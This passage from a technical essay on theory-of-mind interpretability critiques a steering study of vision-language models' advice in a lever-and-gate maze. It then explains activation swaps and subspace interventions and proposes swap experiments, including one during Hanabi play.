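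The flip rates rule out such an effect for the first operator, but the paper doesn't report flip rates for the second operator or the traveller. It does report that recommendations depended on the direction of steering in 39 of 108 measurements across the three protagonists. Steering changed recommendations to the first operator in only three of the 12 combinations of model and direction. If this held for each division of the probe data, the first operator would account for at most 9 of the 39 measurements. At least 30 of the 72 measurements for the second operator and the traveller would then show an effect, so recommendations to those two were much less fixed than the accuracy figures suggest.

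Majumdar and colleagues report *p* = 0.009 for the tendency of these changes to go towards the models' usual answer. They take this as evidence that steering strengthens this default instead of making advice depend on belief. However, the 39 measurements reuse the same scenarios, so they are not independent, and the *p*-value probably overstates the evidence.

They also describe the lack of improvement on the action question as "statistically tight". But their 95 percent upper bound on the gain in accuracy for that question is 18.7 points, which doesn't exclude a gain of 10 or 15 points that would be important in practice. The bound is more than 80 percent as large as the 22.9-point bound for the belief question, the positive control, where the effect is known.

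The bound covers all the measurements, and some individual results are much more precise. With no changes in 144 cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the true flip rate is about 2 percent if the cases are independent, or about 4 percent if the two layouts of a scenario count as one case. So for the first operator in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, chance is a poor explanation for the lack of changed answers. These limits apply only to the final answers, and the scores behind them could still have changed in every case.

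### The claim that survives

The strongest claim the evidence supports is about the first operator in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT. In both models, a direction learned from statements about what the operator saw affected some answers about seeing and knowing. But moving the activations 10 standard deviations either way along that direction, in 56 heads at the last token, did not change whether the model recommended letting go.

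The difference between the questions is real and unlikely to result from faulty code or a small sample. It would occur if the models represented the operator's belief while choosing but did not use it, as Majumdar and colleagues conclude. It would also occur if the models represented the belief only when asked about it, if a strong preference for holding outweighed the belief, or if the direction did not represent the belief at all.

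## Swapping internal states between scenarios, and testing during interaction

CARD's results are hard to interpret partly because its belief direction may represent something other than a belief. Researchers can avoid choosing a direction by copying an internal state from one scenario into another, which is called an interchange intervention. If a model bases its advice on what the lever-operator saw, copying the state from a run where the operator saw the crossing into one where the operator didn't should make the model recommend letting go.

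### Copying a state

For the lever, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Run the model on an original scenario, in which the traveller passes unseen, and ask whether the operator should let go.
2. Run it on a source scenario that differs only in that the operator saw the crossing, and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
3. Run the original scenario again, but replace the activation at that layer and token with the saved one. The later layers then run as usual.
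4. Check whether the advice becomes "let go", the answer that the copied belief implies.

Huang and Chang used the same operation, activation patching, to study counting. An interchange intervention also requires predicting, before the swap, which answer should result. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer.

A yes-or-no question can inflate this measure, because any disturbance that flips the answer from "no" to the predicted "yes" counts as a success. Questions with many possible answers are a stricter test. Researchers can also swap states between two scenarios in which the operator saw the same thing, which should leave the answer unchanged.

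Steering adds the same direction to every scenario, at a strength the researchers choose. In a swap, the difference between two real runs determines the content and size of the change. But a swap copies everything that differs between the runs, so if the lever is near the gate in one maze and far from it in the other, the copied state may include the lever's position as well as the operator's belief.

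### Copying only part of a state

Researchers can narrow the swap to a subspace, a small set of directions within the activation:

*h*′ = *P h*_source + (*I* − *P*) *h*_original

*P* keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. In the earlier two-number example, the activations were (2, 1) when the operator saw the crossing and (1, −2) when it did not, and their positions along the direction (0.6, 0.8) were 2 and −1. Swapping only the component along that direction turns (1, −2) into (2.8, 0.4), which has position 2 along the direction, as in the source, and is otherwise unchanged.

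*Distributed alignment search* keeps the model fixed and learns which subspace to swap, adjusting it until the swap produces the predicted answer as often as possible. Majumdar and colleagues contrast this with CARD, which uses a fixed direction from a probe. A probe finds the direction that is easiest to read rather than the one most effective at changing the answer.

The search can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 if the operator saw the crossing and 0 if not, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but the model would recommend letting go if it rose to 1. Copying the whole activation gives (2, 0), and the advice stays the same. Copying only the component along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), gives (1, 1), and the model recommends letting go. The search would choose this diagonal because it raises the second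 number the most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns of this kind of illusion.

One safeguard is to swap the whole activation as well, and to distrust a subspace if swapping it alone has a larger effect. Another is to remove the subspace during an ordinary run and check whether the model's normal answers get worse.

### How language models look up a belief

Prakash and colleagues (ICLR 2026) concluded from swaps that text-only models look up a belief when asked about it. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "unknown" when asked what a character believes about a drink they didn't see. Some versions also state whether each character can observe the other.

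The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95.2 percent of questions correctly without statements about visibility and 92.3 percent with them. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model answered correctly, which makes the mechanism easier to trace but does not show what happens when a model fails. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closer in size to the models in CARD, scored only 72.2 percent without the statements and 31.0 percent with them.

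Prakash and colleagues describe three *lookbacks*, in which the model stores a marker beside some information and later uses a copy of the marker to retrieve it:

- The *binding lookback* connects a character, an object and a drink. The model marks each as the first or second of its kind and stores these markers together at the word for the drink. When asked about Carla's cup, it uses the markers for Carla and the cup to find the marker for the right drink.
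- The *answer lookback* uses the drink's marker to retrieve the drink itself.
- The *visibility lookback* applies when the story says that one character can observe the other. The model uses a marker for this statement to retrieve information about the observed character, which then affects what it says the observer believes.

To test the answer lookback, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the state at the final token of this run into the original run, where the right answer was "coffee". In the layers where the final token holds only a pointer to the drink, the answer changed to "beer". This is wrong in both stories, but expected if the copied state meant "the first drink", because beer comes first in the original story. In later layers, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases. This pattern is unlikely if copying the state simply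 disrupted the model's processing.

The visibility experiments show that swapping states at only one position can make information the model uses appear to have no effect. Copying the sentence about who can see whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink at layers 10 to 23. Copying the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither swap worked alone, but copying both sets of tokens worked throughout those layers. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the model having already made two copies of the marker, so that replacing only one left them mismatched.

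They found similar layer ranges for the answer lookback on BigToM, the stories about Noor and her milk, but call this evidence preliminary because those stories don't allow all the swaps.

### A shared place for beliefs and facts

A model also needs to choose between what someone believes and what is true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied this in text-only models with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

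Using distributed alignment search, they found a subspace that controls which colour the model gives. When they trained the subspace to change answers about Anna's belief, it also changed answers about reality, with an effect 87 to 95 percent as large. They call the subspace a *value slot* because it holds a colour without marking that colour as a belief or a fact.

Another pair of subspaces, at the end of the question, determined whether the model answered from the belief or from reality. When Steele and colleagues copied the states in these subspaces from sentences about a different object in a different colour, the model always switched between the two colours in the original sentence. If the copied state had contained the colour, the model would have given the source's colour. Removing these subspaces from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about beliefs from 95.6 percent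 to zero and about reality from 100 to 2.2 percent, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect. Because these runs involved no swaps, this is evidence against the possibility, which Steele and colleagues discuss, that swapping itself creates the effect.

A probe at the colour words also classified each colour as belonging to the belief or to reality with 100 percent accuracy. But the subspace that controlled the colour in the answer did not distinguish the two, so this is another case where a probe finds information that a particular mechanism doesn't carry.

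The study is a self-published preprint with no journal or conference listed, so its claims need independent checks. It uses a small set of sentence templates, and one secondary control failed in the Qwen models. If the result holds and extends to VLMs, advice could also go wrong because a model represents both what happened and what the protagonist believes, but uses the wrong one when choosing an action. This would fit Gemma-4's advice to the traveller, which followed the gate instead of the traveller's view. It would not fit the constant advice to operators, because the model could see that the traveller had passed.

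### Swaps in vision-language models

Swaps also work when the information comes from an image. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs, including Qwen2-VL-7B, which CARD also used. Three of the researchers also worked on the lookback study, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. In the simplest task, the model sees three coloured squares in a row or column and has to name the colour of the one beside a given square.

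In one example, the correct square in the original image is the first, which is red. In the source image, it is the third, which is black. Copying the last token's state from the source to the original had no effect in Qwen2-VL-7B up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, it changed the answer to blue, the colour of the third square in the *original* image. At later layers, it changed the answer to black. So the model first identified the position and then retrieved the colour, much as Llama did with drinks.

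Cui and colleagues also exchanged the information about left and right by swapping parts of the image. Swapping only the tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change the model's answer. When they also swapped a strip of background around each square, the model switched to the square on the other side, so information about an object's position was spread beyond the object's own tokens. Likewise, a swap limited to the image tokens for the operator and the lever might miss information about whether the gate is in view.

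These swaps used questions the models answered correctly. Cui and colleagues also tried to correct errors on ordinary photographs by steering, which meant adding the directions for position to all the image tokens instead of swapping states. This corrected 54.5 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, while adding random directions corrected 13.1 percent.

The three studies measured answers about drinks, colours, shapes, objects and spatial relations, not actions. Steele and colleagues state that their sentences don't test whether a model predicts actions from beliefs. A closer example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that when researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board position, its predicted moves became legal for the edited board. But that representation was of the board, not of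 another player's belief.

### A protocol for the lever

A swap experiment on advice about the lever would first need better pairs of scenarios, because in Relay Chain the lever's distance from the gate determines what the operator can see. Researchers could keep the maze fixed and place either a clear or an opaque screen between the lever and the gate. In other mazes, they could vary whether the operator faces towards the gate or away from it. If a probe or subspace learned from the screen mazes represents what the operator saw, it should also work in the mazes that vary the operator's facing direction. Both kinds of maze should include cases in which the traveller never passes.

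The experiment should also separate a belief from a decision. In half the mazes, the lever could work in reverse, so that the gate is open when the lever is up. The model would choose between "up" and "down". An operator who has seen the crossing should move an ordinary lever up and a reversed lever down.

Suppose the source run has a reversed lever and an operator who saw the crossing, while the original run has an ordinary lever and an operator who missed the crossing. The right answer is "down" in both runs. Copying the decision from the source run into the original would change nothing, but copying the belief should move the advice towards "up", which is the right answer in neither run.

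#### Measuring the scores and finding the belief

Before intervening, researchers should record the score for "up" minus the score for "down" in both members of each pair. If this difference is the same in both, the change in view has no net effect on the advice, though two opposing effects could be cancelling out.

Researchers should then train new probes on activations recorded during the action question to distinguish operators who saw the crossing from all others, and test the probes on the other kind of maze. A linear probe can make this distinction by adding up two separate facts, that the traveller passed and that the gate was in view. If it does, cases with only one of these facts should score higher than cases with neither. If the model has already combined the two facts, all cases in which the operator saw no crossing should score about the same.

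#### Making the same swap before both questions

If the question comes last in the prompt, the activations before it are the same whichever question follows. Researchers can swap those activations once and then ask either what the operator saw or where the lever should be. Answers to the first question, which is about belief, show whether the swap worked without relying on separate statements, as CARD does.

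Researchers would need to try the swap at several layers and with several groups of tokens, including those for the image background. Replacing all the image tokens at an early layer is much like showing the model the other image, so it can measure the total effect but can't isolate the belief. Swapping only a learned subspace might isolate it, if researchers find the subspace with one set of mazes and test it on another. They should also repeat the swap at tokens after the question, since the model may not combine the facts until then.

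#### Checking that the advice can change

The action question needs its own positive control. Copying the internal states for the part of the prompt that says how the lever works from one scenario to the other should change the advice from "down" to "up" or the reverse. If it doesn't, the model may be unable to use any information about the situation, in which case its failure isn't specific to beliefs. InternVL2.5 would be a good first model to test, because its answers about what the first operator knew were much better than its advice.

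Researchers should also train a copy of the model to give the right advice and confirm that it succeeds in new mazes of both kinds. If it does, its advice must depend on what the operator saw, or on something that closely tracks it, so the method is inadequate if the swap has no effect on this copy. Researchers should search for the right layers separately in each model, because training may change where the information is.

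Researchers could train a second copy to always answer "down" except on belief questions, which it would still answer correctly. This copy would be a known negative, so any large effect measured in it would probably come from the method itself.

#### Varying the strength

Researchers can scale a subspace swap with a factor *β*:

*h*′ = *h*_original + *β P*(*h*_source − *h*_original)

At *β* = 0 nothing changes, and at *β* = 1 the swap is complete. If the belief affects the advice, the score should usually move steadily in the predicted direction as *β* rises from 0 to 1. An effect that appears only at *β* = 5 would be much weaker evidence, because the model may never normally reach such a state.

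The comparison also needs edits along random directions, enlarged to match the size of the real edit. Each token's activation has 3,584 numbers, so eight random directions would contain on average only 0.2 percent of the squared difference between two activations. If they weren't enlarged, these edits would hardly change anything, and even a poor subspace could look effective beside them.

The trained copy also makes a null result easier to interpret. Suppose a swap changes the trained copy's score by 6 points and the original model's score by 0.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3 for the original model. The effect in the original model is then probably at most 5 percent of the effect in a model that uses the belief. That is much more informative than reporting that no answers changed.

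### What each cause predicts

The four causes of wrong advice would produce different results. The first row shows a working model for comparison, and "the swap" refers to the swap made before the question.

| Cause | Probe during the action question | Belief answer after the swap | Advice after the swap | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the model uses the belief | Succeeds | Changes | Changes as predicted | Removing the belief should make the advice worse |
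| The model doesn't represent the belief | Fails, as it does during the belief question | Doesn't change | Scores don't change | A clearer image might help |
| It computes the belief only when asked | Fails, but succeeds during the belief question | Changes | Scores don't change | Copying the belief from a belief question might change the advice |
| It represents the belief, which has no effect | Succeeds | Changes | Scores don't change | Copying the lever rule should still change the advice |
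| Another consideration outweighs the belief | Succeeds | Changes | Scores change, but the answer may not | A lower penalty for letting go too early should change the answer |

It is hardest to tell a belief that the model computes only when asked from one that has no effect. Telling them apart depends on the probe, which might miss a belief encoded nonlinearly. A small nonlinear probe could help if it also passed the test on new kinds of maze. Copying the internal state that represents a belief from one question to another is less decisive, because that state may not fit its new context.

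A belief may also have no effect because the model lacks a rule for using it. If a swap changes the advice only after the prompt states when an operator should let go, the model probably lacked that rule. If the swap still has no effect, even though the model can explain the rule and the lever control works, a missing connection between the belief and the advice becomes more plausible.

Real models may combine several causes. For instance, a model might compute the belief in easy mazes but not in crowded ones, so researchers should report results for each type of maze as well as the average.

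### Intervening while a model plays

Even this protocol asks a model for advice in a situation that someone else has set up. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that the decisive experiment would change a model's represented beliefs *during* interaction, in a game such as Hanabi. They know of no one who has done this. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about each other's cards. To play well, a model has to take into account what the other players know without being asked about it.

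Suppose a partner holds a red 2, which the team needs next. In one game, the partner knows from earlier hints that the card is a red 2. In another, with the same cards and the same number of hints left, the earlier hints were about other cards. The model should give a hint about the red 2 only in the second game. Researchers could copy the model's internal state representing the partner's knowledge from the first game into the second. If the model uses that state to choose its actions, it should become less likely to give the hint.

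This would test the explanation that van Duijn and colleagues consider still open, that models represent beliefs but don't use them to choose actions. The model isn't asked about the partner's mind, so it has no explicit cue to work out what the partner knows. Success would show that it does so unprompted, which a test with a belief question or a reminder can't show. Because many moves are possible, a random disturbance is also less likely to produce the predicted one.

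Play also tests whether a model updates its beliefs. If the partner discards the red 2 after the swap, the model should infer that the partner didn't know what it was. Researchers could check whether the model's next move reflects that inference or still follows the copied belief. A single question can't test this because nothing happens after the answer.

The experiment would be difficult because the model could recover the original belief after a swap. If models look up information when they need it, as Prakash and colleagues found, a change at the last token may disappear on the next turn, when the model reads the game's history again. Researchers might have to change the states at the earlier hints or repeat the swap every turn. Many agents also write out their reasoning or keep notes outside the model, and the original belief could survive in that text. A swap could then fail even if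 the model uses beliefs to choose its moves.

They would also need a model that plays reasonably well and whose internal states they can access. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Hanabi games played by GPT-4-turbo, but its internal states are inaccessible because the model is available only through its developer's service. An easier first step for VLMs would be a version of Relay Chain in which the model controls an operator itself. The model would have only two moves to choose from, but it would have to decide at every step whether its partner had passed. Letting go too early would shut the gate for the rest of the game.
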